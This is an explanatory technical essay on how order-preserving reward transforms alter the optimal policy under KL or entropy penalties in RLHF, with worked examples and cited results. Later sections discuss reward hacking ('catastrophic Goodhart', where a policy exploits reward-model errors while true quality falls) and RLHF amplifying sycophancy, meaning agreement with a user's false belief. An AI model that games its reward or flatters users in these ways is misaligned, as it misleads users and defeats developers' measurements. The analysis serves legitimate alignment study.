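# Why monotone reward transforms change stochastic and KL-regularized policy optima

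## What do a reward, a policy and an increasing transform mean?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system tries things and improves using a reward, which is a number that grades what it did. Developers of language models use rewards to change how a model answers after it has learned to predict text. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward to people's judgments about which of two answers is better, then adjust the model so that its answers score higher. A monotone transform of a reward replaces every score with a new one but keeps the scores in the same order. Squaring positive scores does this, and so does taking their square roots. Such a transform makes no difference to a system that only has to name its single best answer, because the same answer still scores highest. But a language model produces its answers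 at random, with some probability for each, and the usual training objective penalizes it for moving away from the probabilities it started with. Under that objective, a transform that keeps the ranking can still change which probabilities are best.

### Prompts, outputs and policies

A user sends a language model a prompt, and the model returns an output (many papers write "completion" or "response"). The same prompt can produce different outputs because the model samples its words at random. A policy, written π, assigns a probability to every possible output for each prompt.

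Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF usually treats a whole output as one action with one reward, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model wrote. In textbook reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program acts many times, and each action changes the situation it faces next. RLHF can therefore be analyzed one prompt at a time, using a list of outputs with a probability and a reward for each.

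That list is far too long to write down for a real model, so this example uses a prompt with only three possible outputs, A, B and C, whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Before any training on this reward, the model produces A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1, so the best output is also the rarest. These starting probabilities are the reference policy, written π₀. In practice, the reference policy is usually a model that has already been trained on example answers to follow instructions.

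The expected reward of a policy is the average reward of its outputs, weighted by their probabilities. For the reference policy, that is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Swapping the probabilities of A and C gives the policy (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), which has an expected reward of 1.5. A policy that always produces C has an expected reward of 2, the maximum possible.

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

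H(π) = −Σ π(y) ln π(y),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. A policy that always produces C has entropy 0. Equal probabilities for all three outputs give the maximum, ln 3 or about 1.10, and the reference policy comes to about 0.90. The swapped policy has the same entropy as the reference policy, since the formula takes no account of which output holds which probability.

To measure how far a new policy has moved from the old one, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

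KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

This is the average, under the new policy, of the log ratio between an output's new probability and its old one. It is zero only when the two policies are identical. For the swapped policy it is 0.1 × ln(1/6) + 0.3 × ln 1 + 0.6 × ln 6, about 0.90. For the policy that always produces C it is ln 10, about 2.30. Because the average weights each output by its new probability, making a rare output common adds a lot to the sum, while an output that the new policy never produces adds nothing.

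The standard training objective puts these pieces together:

expected reward − β × KL(π‖π₀).

A larger penalty weight β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, even where moving away would increase reward. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty of this kind. Zhao (2026) explains the reasons for the penalty in *From Approximation to Emergence*. A learned reward is reliable only near the kind of text that people judged, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few strange outputs that the reward wrongly scores highly. Other objectives add β times the entropy, which rewards the policy for keeping its probability spread across outputs.

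### Increasing transforms and the best single output

A function g is strictly increasing if g(a) > g(b) whenever a > b. Squaring turns the rewards (0, 1, 2) into (0, 1, 4), and the square root turns them into (0, 1, 1.41). Squaring is increasing here only because none of the rewards is negative. With rewards of −2 and −1, it would rank the worse output higher. A function that sent 1 and 2 to the same value would not be strictly increasing, and it would create a tie between B and C.

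On every such scale C remains the best single output, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Since r(C) > r(y) for every other output y, the definition of g gives g(r(C)) > g(r(y)) for every other y.
2. An average of the values g(r(y)) cannot exceed the largest of them, so no policy has a higher expected transformed reward than the one that always produces C.

The second line also covers random policies if only the reward distinguishes one policy from another in the objective, which is not the case when the objective includes a KL penalty.

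### Ordinal and cardinal information

If we know only that C beats B and B beats A, we have ordinal information. The rewards (0, 1, 2), (0, 1, 4) and (0, 1, 1.41) for A, B and C all give this ranking, and any strictly increasing transform preserves it.

However, the order of the rewards alone does not settle every choice between random policies. If A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, a policy that always produces B has the same expected reward, 1, as a policy that produces A half the time and C half the time. Squaring the rewards raises the second policy's expected reward to 2, and taking square roots lowers it to about 0.71. The first policy stays at 1 in both cases, so the second is better after squaring and worse after taking roots. The comparison depends on the size of the step from B to C relative to the step from A to B, which is cardinal information. These steps are equal on the original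 scale, but squaring makes the upper step three times the lower one, and taking roots makes it about 0.41 times the lower one.

A positive affine transform, which multiplies by a positive number and adds a constant, does not change this ratio of steps. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one example. Tripling the rewards (0, 1, 2) and adding 5 gives (5, 8, 11), and the two steps are still equal. Economists who study choice under risk usually work with utilities of this kind, whose zero point and unit are set by convention.

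A stricter scale fixes the unit as well, so only adding a constant leaves the reward's meaning unchanged. On this scale, (5, 6, 7) is equivalent to (0, 1, 2), but (5, 8, 11) is not. The usual way of learning a reward from people produces a reward on this scale.

### Where learned rewards come from

People find it hard to say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, as Zhao remarks, and much easier to say which of two answers they prefer. So developers collect prompts with pairs of outputs, have annotators mark the better output in each pair, and convert the marks into scores. The conversion nearly always rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. Each item i has a positive strength pᵢ, and it beats item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing the reward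 r as the logarithm of the strength gives

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into one half. In the example, the reward gap of 1 between C and B means that people prefer C in about 73 percent of comparisons. The gap between B and A is also 1, so they prefer B to A equally often. They prefer C to A, with a gap of 2, in about 88 percent. These percentages correspond to odds of about 2.7 to 1 and 7.4 to 1. The reward is called a log-odds reward because the reward gaps, 1 and 2, are the natural logarithms of those odds.

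To fit the reward, developers usually take a language model and attach a final layer that outputs a single number instead of the next word. They then adjust the whole network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) to the quantity that training minimizes. With rewards of 0 for A and 2 for C, an annotator who prefers C adds 0.13, and one who prefers A adds 2.13. Annotators typically compare a given output with another only once. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this with public chatbot rankings, where 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. The 73 percent in a reward model's fit is therefore the network's estimate from similar cases, not a share of votes counted on that pair.

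Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so adding any function c(x) of the prompt x to the reward leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The c(x) terms cancel when the rewards of two outputs to the same prompt are subtracted. For example, the rewards (0, 1, 2) and (5, 6, 7) fit the data equally well, and the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. As Zhao warns, the zero level of a learned reward is arbitrary for each prompt, so a raw score can't be read as an absolute measure of quality. This freedom depends on annotators comparing outputs only within a prompt. Sun and colleagues also try comparisons across prompts, and with enough of those to link all the prompts, only a single constant for the whole dataset would remain free.

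*Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) notes, however, that multiplying all utilities by ten preserves their order but sharply changes the predicted probabilities. In the example, people would then prefer C to B in more than 99.99 percent of comparisons instead of 73 percent. Squaring the rewards changes the figure to 95 percent, and taking square roots changes it to 60. We can therefore distinguish these scales using preference data, so a Bradley–Terry fit contains more information than a ranking.

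The free constant also affects the result of any nonlinear transform applied to the reward after fitting, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Squaring a learned reward is therefore not well defined until the constant is fixed. For example, squaring (0, 1, 2) gives steps of 1 and 3, while squaring the equally good fit (5, 6, 7) gives steps of 11 and 13.

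### How reliably people prefer, and how much

Log-odds measure how reliably people prefer one output to another, which need not match how much better the preferred output is. Nearly everyone offered a choice between 101 dollars and 100 dollars will take the 101, so the log-odds are very large even though the gain is only one dollar. The log-odds can also be near zero when people care a great deal about the choice, if similar numbers favor each output.

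Wang and colleagues give a version with language-model outputs. Suppose one output beats a reference answer 99 percent of the time and another beats it 99.9 percent of the time. Their log-odds against the reference are about 4.6 and 6.9, a gap of 2.3, which is larger than the distance from A to C in the example. Yet if the reference answer was already good, a reader would hardly notice the difference between the two outputs. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) makes the more general objection that a Bradley–Terry fit gives equal weight to two improvements that people choose equally often, even when one matters far more. In its experiments, the model also poorly predicted labelers' direct ratings of strength.

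Some choice theorists treat the difference in utility between two options as the intensity of the preference. In *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020), mistakes become rarer as this intensity grows, so an observer can recover it from the pattern of noisy choices. This inference is reasonable when intensity is the only thing that makes a choice easy, but it fails in the 101-dollar example, where the choice is easy because the comparison is obvious. Sun and colleagues assume only that the probability of an annotator being right is some unspecified increasing function of the true gap. Under that assumption, the choice frequencies rank the gaps by size without measuring them, which seems about as much as the choices alone can support.

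### The same ranking, a different best policy

Sun and colleagues argue from the invariance of the best output that a reward model needs to match the true reward only up to a monotone transform. In their view, the transform may change the preference probabilities but will not affect the result of optimization. The two-line proof supports this for picking the highest-scoring output from a set. Wang and colleagues also start from the fact that every monotone transform preserves the ranking, but they ask whether some transforms are better than others for training under a KL penalty. That question matters only if different transforms can lead to different trained models.

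The example is small enough to check by hand. With β = 1, the objective (expected reward minus KL divergence) takes these values for the three policies already described:

| Policy: probabilities of A, B, C | KL divergence | Rewards (0, 1, 2) | Squared (0, 1, 4) | Root (0, 1, 1.41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Swapped (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.25 |
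| Always C (0, 0, 1) | 2.30 | −0.30 | 1.70 | −0.89 |

C is the best output in every column, but the ranking of the policies differs in each. On the original scale, the swapped policy scores highest, and the policy that always produces C scores below the reference policy. Squaring the rewards lifts the policy that always produces C from last place to a close second. With square roots, the reference policy scores highest because the gain in reward from moving away from it is smaller than the KL penalty. Each policy's KL penalty is the same in every column because it depends only on probabilities, so the transform changes only the expected reward. The best possible policy, which is not one of these three, multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one, so it also changes from column to column.

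## Which policy is best under a KL or entropy penalty, and which transforms leave it unchanged?

### Deriving the tilted policy

A few lines of algebra find the policy that maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty. For one prompt, the objective written out in full is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

1. Write each reward as r(y) = β ln exp(r(y)/β), so that it can join the logarithm in the second sum. The objective becomes J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).
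2. The weights π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not usually add up to one. Call their sum Z, the partition function, and divide by it to get the tilted policy, π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
3. Replace each weight by Z π*(y). The probabilities π(y) sum to one, so Z comes out of the sum as a constant:

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only best policy and its score is β ln Z.

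In the example with β = 1, the weights of A, B and C are 0.6 × 1, 0.3 × e and 0.1 × e², or 0.600, 0.815 and 0.739. They add up to Z = 2.154, and dividing by Z gives π* = (0.279, 0.379, 0.343). Its score is ln 2.154, about 0.77. The swapped policy, which was the best of the three in the earlier table, scored 0.60, and the shortfall of about 0.16 equals its KL divergence from π*. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) recommends comparing training methods by this objective because a higher score always means a smaller divergence from the best policy.

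C has the highest reward, yet B is the most probable output under π*. The formula implies that for any two outputs

π*(y) / π*(y′) = [π₀(y) / π₀(y′)] × exp( (r(y) − r(y′)) / β ).

C starts with a third of B's probability. At β = 1, C's reward advantage of 1 multiplies that ratio by about 2.72, so C remains slightly less likely than B. C becomes more likely than B once β falls below 1/ln 3, or about 0.91.

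These results describe the policy that maximizes the objective, which a training run may not reach. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proves that π* is the unique maximizer for a finite set of outputs, but it assumes, as a stated simplification, that training produces π*. A real run adjusts a network's weights using sampled outputs, and it can stop early or get stuck.

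### Entropy bonuses and extreme penalty weights

Adding β × H(π) to the expected reward leads to the same solution with a uniform reference policy. If π₀ gives each of n outputs the probability 1/n, then KL(π‖π₀) = ln n − H(π), so the two objectives differ only by the constant β ln n. The best policy is

π*(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Σ exp(r(y′)/β),

which machine-learning texts call the softmax of the rewards. In the example with β = 1, it gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. C gets almost twice as much as under the KL penalty because it no longer starts out rare. Every result below about the KL penalty also holds for the entropy bonus, with a uniform π₀.

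When β is very large, all the factors exp(r/β) are close to 1, so π* is close to π₀. As β approaches zero, π* concentrates on the output with the highest reward. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, they split the probability in proportion to their probabilities under π₀.

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0 |
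| 4 | 0.522 | 0.335 | 0.143 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.946 | 1.94 | 2.02 |
| Near zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

An increasing transform leaves the first and last rows of probabilities unchanged but changes the policies in between. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that, for a family of transforms and a reward that varies continuously, the KL divergence between the best policies under two transforms shrinks in proportion to β as β approaches zero. The family cannot include both r and 2r, for example. Suppose the reward under π₀ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. As β falls, the best policies for r and 2r both concentrate on rewards near 1, but the policy for 2r stays twice as tightly concentrated. The KL divergence of the first policy from the second therefore approaches 1 − ln 2, about 0.31, rather than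 zero.

### The transforms that keep π*

Taking logarithms in the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln( π*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β ln Z.

In the example, the logarithms of the three probability ratios are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, and adding ln Z = 0.77 returns the rewards 0, 1 and 2. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) uses this equation to assign a reward to any change in a model's behavior, even one caused only by rewording the prompt. It treats the changed policy as if it were the best policy for some reward and solves for that reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model on preference pairs without fitting a reward model, is based on the same equation. Z is the same for all outputs to a prompt, so it cancels when one output's reward is subtracted from another's.

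The equation also settles which transforms are harmless. With β fixed, two rewards r and r′ have the same best policy exactly when r′(y) = r(y) + c(x) for every output y that π₀ can produce, where c(x) depends only on the prompt x. The proof has two directions:

1. Adding c(x) multiplies every weight by exp(c(x)/β). It multiplies Z by the same factor, which cancels.
2. If r and r′ share a best policy, solve for both rewards and subtract. The terms with π* disappear, leaving r′(y) − r(y) = β ln Z′ − β ln Z, which does not depend on y.

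Comparison data determine rewards only up to the same additive constant, so two Bradley–Terry fits that predict the same preferences have the same best policy at any given β.

Doubling the reward does change π* at a fixed β, but a developer can undo the change by doubling β as well. Suppose the developer may choose a new weight β′ after applying a transform g. The rewards enter π* only through r/β, so the policy stays the same exactly when g(r)/β′ = r/β + constant, or

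g(r) = (β′/β) r + c.

Both β and β′ are positive, so g must be a positive affine transform on the reward values that occur. Conversely, any transform ar + c with a > 0 leaves π* unchanged if β′ = aβ. For example, the rewards (5, 8, 11) with a weight of 3 have the same best policy as (0, 1, 2) with a weight of 1. Squaring the rewards makes the two gaps between consecutive rewards unequal, and no β′ can make them equal again.

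The constant c can differ between prompts, but the multiplier a must be the same for all prompts if they share one penalty weight. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) states a matching result for the entropy bonus. The rewards that keep a given policy π optimal are those equal to the bonus weight times ln π plus a function of the situation alone.

Developers often standardize a reward by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) proves that two rewards related by a positive affine transform become identical after this step. Under the reference policy, the rewards (0, 1, 2) have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.67, and both (0, 1, 2) and (5, 8, 11) become (−0.75, 0.75, 2.24). Standardizing removes the arbitrary unit, but it also changes the penalty's relative weight. Using the standardized reward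 with β = 1 is equivalent to using (0, 1, 2) with β = 0.67. If developers standardize each prompt separately, each prompt in effect gets its own β.

### A fixed KL budget

The penalty subtracts β from the expected reward for each unit of divergence, without fixing the total divergence. Under a budget, the goal is to maximize expected reward while keeping divergence at or below a limit Δ. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives the solutions of both problems, and they have the same form. The best policy under a budget is a tilted policy with some weight λ in place of β, chosen so that its divergence equals Δ. Any other policy within the budget has no greater divergence, so if it had a higher expected reward, it would also have a higher penalized score with weight λ. This is impossible because the tilted policy maximizes that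 score.

With a fixed budget, rescaling the rewards no longer changes the best policy, and λ doesn't have to be adjusted by hand. A budget of 0.30 gives λ = 1 for the rewards (0, 1, 2) and λ = 3 for (5, 8, 11), and the policy is (0.279, 0.379, 0.343) in both cases. A budget above 2.30 allows the policy that always produces C, so the limit has no effect. Under a smaller budget, nonlinear transforms can still change the best policy because they change the relative sizes of the reward gaps.

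With many prompts, the effect of rescaling rewards depends on whether the prompts share one divergence budget. Mroueh limits the average divergence over prompts, which gives all prompts the same λ. Multiplying all rewards by 3 then leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but tripling the rewards for only one prompt shifts more of the shared budget to it. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits the divergence for each prompt separately. Each prompt then has its own λ, so the optimal policy stays the same even if each prompt's rewards are multiplied by a different positive constant.

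Training runs often fall between a fixed penalty and a fixed budget. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. Such a run behaves much like one with a budget, so the unit of the reward matters less than it would if β were fixed.

### Rewards with two values

Some tasks have only correct and incorrect outputs, such as a math problem with a known answer. Let a correct output earn 1 and an incorrect one 0. Two points always lie on a straight line, so any strictly increasing g satisfies

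g(r) = g(0) + [g(1) − g(0)] r

for both values of r. Every increasing transform is therefore positive affine here. Using g with penalty weight β has the same effect as using the original rewards with weight β / [g(1) − g(0)].

The tilted policy multiplies the odds of a correct output by exp(1/β) and leaves relative probabilities unchanged within the correct outputs and within the incorrect ones. At β = 1, a model that is right 10 percent of the time moves to 23 percent. If the reward for a correct output is 5 instead of 1, β = 1 has the same effect as β = 0.2 did before, and the model moves to 94 percent. A developer who tunes β can reach the same policies with either reward.

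This holds only when there are two reward values and every prompt uses the same pair. If partly correct answers get half credit, there is a third value, and the relative sizes of the gaps between values matter again. Standardizing rewards separately for each prompt also breaks the equivalence. With β = 1, a prompt that the model solves half the time gets an effective penalty weight of 0.5, the standard deviation of its rewards. A prompt that it solves once in a hundred attempts gets about 0.1, so the penalty is weaker on problems the model rarely solves.

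Reversing the two values is a much more serious error than stretching them. Dandapanthula and colleagues describe a case where a base model rarely produces bad outputs, the true reward is 0 for good outputs and −1 for bad ones, and an automatic judge mistakenly gives bad outputs a positive score. Suppose bad outputs have probability 0.01 and the judge scores them +1. The judge's mean squared error on samples from the base model is only 0.04, because nearly all samples are good outputs that it scores correctly. But the policy that is optimal for the judge's scores produces bad outputs 2.7 percent of the time at β = 1 and 60 percent at β = 0.2. With the true reward, the share at β = 0.2 would be below 0.01 percent. Under the judge's scores, lowering β increases the share of bad outputs, and no positive β brings it below the base model's 1 percent.

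### When no best policy exists

The derivation divides by Z, so Z must be finite, as it always is when the list of outputs is finite. But Mroueh notes that reward models usually end in a linear layer whose output has no upper limit, and theorists often model reward scores with a distribution over the whole real line. The sum or integral for Z can then diverge.

If Z is infinite, the objective has no maximum. To see this, keep only the outputs with rewards up to some threshold t and tilt the reference policy among those. The resulting policy scores β ln Z_t, where Z_t is the part of Z that comes from the outputs kept. As t rises, Z_t grows without limit, and so does the score. (When Z is finite, the tilted policy must also have a finite expected reward, which can fail only at the exact β where Z is about to diverge.)

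If the reward follows a standard normal distribution under π₀, its density is proportional to exp(−r²/2). Tilting multiplies this density by exp(r/β), and completing the square gives a constant times exp(−(r − 1/β)²/2). The tilted distribution is therefore normal with the same variance and mean 1/β. Mean reward rises by 1/β and the KL divergence from π₀ is 1/(2β²), so the gain equals √(2 KL). Halving β doubles the gain and quadruples the divergence. Mroueh shows that no policy can gain more at a given divergence if the reward's tails under π₀ are no heavier than those of a standard normal distribution.

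The signed square r|r| is a strictly increasing transform that squares the size of a score and keeps its sign. With this transform, the exponent of the tilted density for positive scores becomes −r²/2 + r²/β, which falls as r grows only if β is above 2. At β = 2 the two terms cancel, so the density is constant for positive scores and Z is infinite. At β = 2.1 the best policy still exists, but the positive half of its score distribution has the shape of a normal curve with a variance of 21, compared with 1 before training.

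With r³ or exp(r), the reward term eventually outgrows r²/2 however large β is, so no optimum exists. A bounded transform, such as the logistic function σ, avoids this problem. Because σ keeps transformed rewards between 0 and 1, Z cannot exceed exp(1/β), and the best policy can make an output at most exp(1/β) times as probable as under π₀.

| Transform of a standard normal reward | Penalty weights with a best policy | Best policy under any fixed KL budget? |
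|---|---|---|
| None | Every β | Yes |
| Signed square | β above 2 | Yes |
| Cube | None | No |
| Exponential | None | No |
| Logistic function | Every β | Yes |

For the signed square, the divergence of the tilted policy grows from zero to infinity as λ falls toward 2. Any budget can therefore be matched by some λ above 2, even though the penalty form has no solution at β = 1. A budget does not help with the cube or the exponential, as the theorem below explains.

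Real models have finitely many outputs of limited length, so Z stays finite, but where Z would diverge in the idealized case, the policy puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs. For example, if a million outputs are equally likely under π₀ and their scores follow a standard normal distribution, the top score is about 4.9 and the next about 4.7. With the original scores and β = 1, the tilted policy still spreads its probability over a very large number of outputs. Exponentiating the scores raises the top two to about 133 and 107, and the gap of 26 gives the first output practically all the probability. The policy's KL divergence from π₀ is then ln 1,000,000, about 13.8.

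### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

A heavy tail matters most when it comes from errors in the learned reward. Kwa and colleagues write this reward as V + X, where V is the output's true value and X is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. If the reward is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite at every β.

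Their central theorem concerns policies close to π₀. If the reward is heavy-tailed under π₀, then for any target M and any positive ε, however small, some policy has an expected reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. The construction has three steps:

1. Choose a high threshold t and a constant c.
2. Raise the total probability of outputs with rewards above t to c/t and scale down the rest. The boosted outputs contribute at least c to the expected reward, because each is worth more than t.
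3. Compute the cost in divergence, which is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/P), where P is the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/P) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost goes to zero as t rises.

Suppose that under the reference policy, the reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. Moving 1% of the probability to rewards above 1,000 raises the expected reward by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15 from the reference policy. Moving 0.001% to rewards above 1,000,000 gives the same increase at a divergence of about 0.0003. If the reward has a standard normal distribution instead, moving 1% of the probability above 1,000 requires a divergence of about 5,000.

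If V has light tails, a policy this close to π₀ cannot change V's average by much. The learned reward can then rise without limit while the true value stays almost the same. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful once people target it. Applying a bounded function to the average reward does not prevent it. The policy can still bring the transformed average close to its ceiling at almost no divergence, so near-optimal policies barely improve the true value.

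The theorem proves that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together in the penalty form, which could still improve the true value. They also prove that if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the expected true value of the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. This result requires somewhat thinner tails than their definition of "light" does. For example, the signed square of a normal reward is light-tailed by that definition, but it has no best policy when β is 2 or less.

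Independence is the harder condition to meet. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value follows a standard normal distribution and large errors occur only for outputs of middling value. Selecting for ever higher learned rewards then favors middling outputs with large errors, and the average true value returns to zero even though all tails are light. They suspect this kind of dependence explains why true quality fell in earlier experiments as optimization continued.

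They also measured two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores looked approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores also looked approximately normal on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Because random samples seldom reach the far tail, they also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary outputs, but the chat model would almost never write it. Producing it one percent of the time would raise the divergence by 13.35 and the average reward by about 0.02. This is evidence against a heavy tail in those models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences and measured the tail of the whole reward, not of its error.

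Two years later, Zhang and colleagues similarly reported that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study heavy tails, they had to create them with an increasing transform, sign(r)|r|^κ, with κ set to 6, 8 or 10. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the transformed scores of a small reward model, with β = 1, and used a stronger reward model to check the results. Under the KL penalty, the reward from the small reward model generally kept rising as the policy moved away from π₀, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. The two separated more clearly as κ increased.

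The transform kept the ranking of outputs, so the experiment shows that a change of scale alone can spoil a training run. But such large powers also change the size of the rewards (a score of 3 becomes 6,561 when κ is 8), so some of the damage may come from the penalty being too weak relative to them. Heavy tails can also appear without an artificial transform. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to exploit weaknesses in a reward model, the upper tail of its rewards grew heavier under a KL penalty, and a second reward model's score eventually fell.

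Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more strongly. For order 2, the best policy under a budget multiplies each reference probability by r − t, or by zero if the reward is below the threshold t. With t = −1, the example gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Positive affine transforms again leave the policy unchanged, because t adjusts to them. A best policy now exists whenever the squared reward has a finite average under π₀, and the exponential of a normally distributed reward meets this condition. In the experiments, the stronger model's score rose and then leveled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

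*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates how heavy the reward tail is for each prompt and moves from exponential weights toward linear ones when the tail is heavy. It first scales the rewards to between 0 and 1, where a "heavy" tail means that many outputs score near the maximum. Z is always finite on that scale, so the estimates do not test the condition in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

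Kwa and colleagues accept that a developer can also prevent catastrophic Goodhart by making the reward itself bounded or light-tailed, but they warn that this can introduce error when the true reward is heavy-tailed. In their example, a stock-trading agent's returns include rare, enormous gains and losses. If its designers bound the reward for these returns, the agent has no reason to take the largest ones into account.

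## What do other increasing transforms change, and what stays the same?

### Squares and square roots in the example

Squaring the rewards of A, B and C, or taking their square roots, leaves C as the best single output, but the best policy under the KL penalty changes a lot. At β = 1 the tilted policies are:

| Rewards of A, B, C | A | B | C | Average original reward | KL from π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
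| Original (0, 1, 2) | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Squared (0, 1, 4) | 0.087 | 0.119 | 0.794 | 1.71 | 1.37 |
| Root (0, 1, 1.41) | 0.328 | 0.446 | 0.225 | 0.90 | 0.16 |

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the KL divergence of a tilted policy equals its average reward divided by β, minus ln Z. The last column applies this identity to the transformed reward.

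The differences come from the gaps between rewards. A and B are 1 apart on all three scales, so B is always 1.36 times as probable as A. B and C are 1, 3 or 0.41 apart, depending on the scale. C starts with a third of B's probability, and the tilt multiplies that ratio by the exponential of the gap, which is 2.72, 20.1 or 1.51. C ends up 0.91, 6.7 or 0.50 times as probable as B, so the most probable output is C after squaring and B on the other two scales.

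A larger β would weaken the influence of the squared rewards on the policy, but it could not restore the original policy, because changing β can undo only a positive affine transform. As β varies, the optimal policy under each reward scale follows a different path from π₀ to the policy that always produces C, and these paths meet only at their endpoints.

A transform that barely changes the rewards can't move the policy far. In *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that if two rewards differ by at most ε on every output, the KL divergence between their tilted policies is at most 2ε/β. They use the result to study errors in learned rewards for robot control, but it also applies to deliberate transforms. In the example, adding 0.29 to the square roots brings them within 0.29 of the original rewards, so the bound at β = 1 is 0.59. The actual divergence of the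 first policy from the third is only 0.04. The bound grows as β falls, so the same small change can matter more under a weaker penalty.

### A side behavior can rise on one scale and fall on another

Developers often care about traits that the reward does not measure directly, such as an output's length or tone. Suppose only B has such a trait. Training raises the trait's frequency from 0.30 to 0.379 with the original rewards and to 0.446 with their square roots, but lowers it to 0.119 with their squares.

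The tilt multiplies B's probability by exp(r(B)/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under π₀. B therefore gains probability only if exp(r(B)/β) is greater than Z. Its value is 2.72 on all three scales, while Z is 2.15 for the original rewards, 1.83 for the roots and 6.88 for the squares. B loses probability under squaring because C's reward rises, which raises Z, while B's reward stays the same.

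Whether B gains or loses probability also depends on β. With the original rewards, B's probability stays above 0.30 for every β above 0.56. With the squared rewards, it does so only for β above 3.04, so between those two values B gains probability under the original rewards but loses it under the squared ones. Cubing the rewards gives (0, 1, 8), whose average under π₀ is 1.1. B's reward of 1 is already below that average, so B loses probability at every β.

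Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general formula. Let b(y) measure the trait in output y. Then

average of b under π* − average of b under π₀ = Cov( b, exp(r/β) ) / Z,

where the covariance is taken under π₀. It is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to have larger factors. For the original rewards, the covariance is 0.3 × (2.718 − 2.154) = 0.169, and dividing by Z gives the increase of 0.079. For the squared rewards, the same calculation gives a decrease of 0.181.

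When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the trait's average changes by approximately Cov(b, r)/β. For a trait that an output either has or lacks, the direction of the change then depends only on whether outputs with the trait or outputs without it have the higher average reward. At smaller β, the direction depends on the two groups' averages of exp(r/β), which a few very high rewards can dominate.

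Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which this reverses the result. For example, suppose a user states a false belief. Every output that agrees with the user has a reward of 1. Of the outputs that correct the user, 90 percent have a reward of 0 and 10 percent have a reward of 5. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.5, so a weak tilt (large β) makes agreement more common. Once β falls below about 3.3, the tilt favors the high-reward corrections enough to make agreement less common. Lowering the reward of those corrections from 5 to 2 doesn't change how the outputs rank, but agreement now becomes more common for every β above 0.46.

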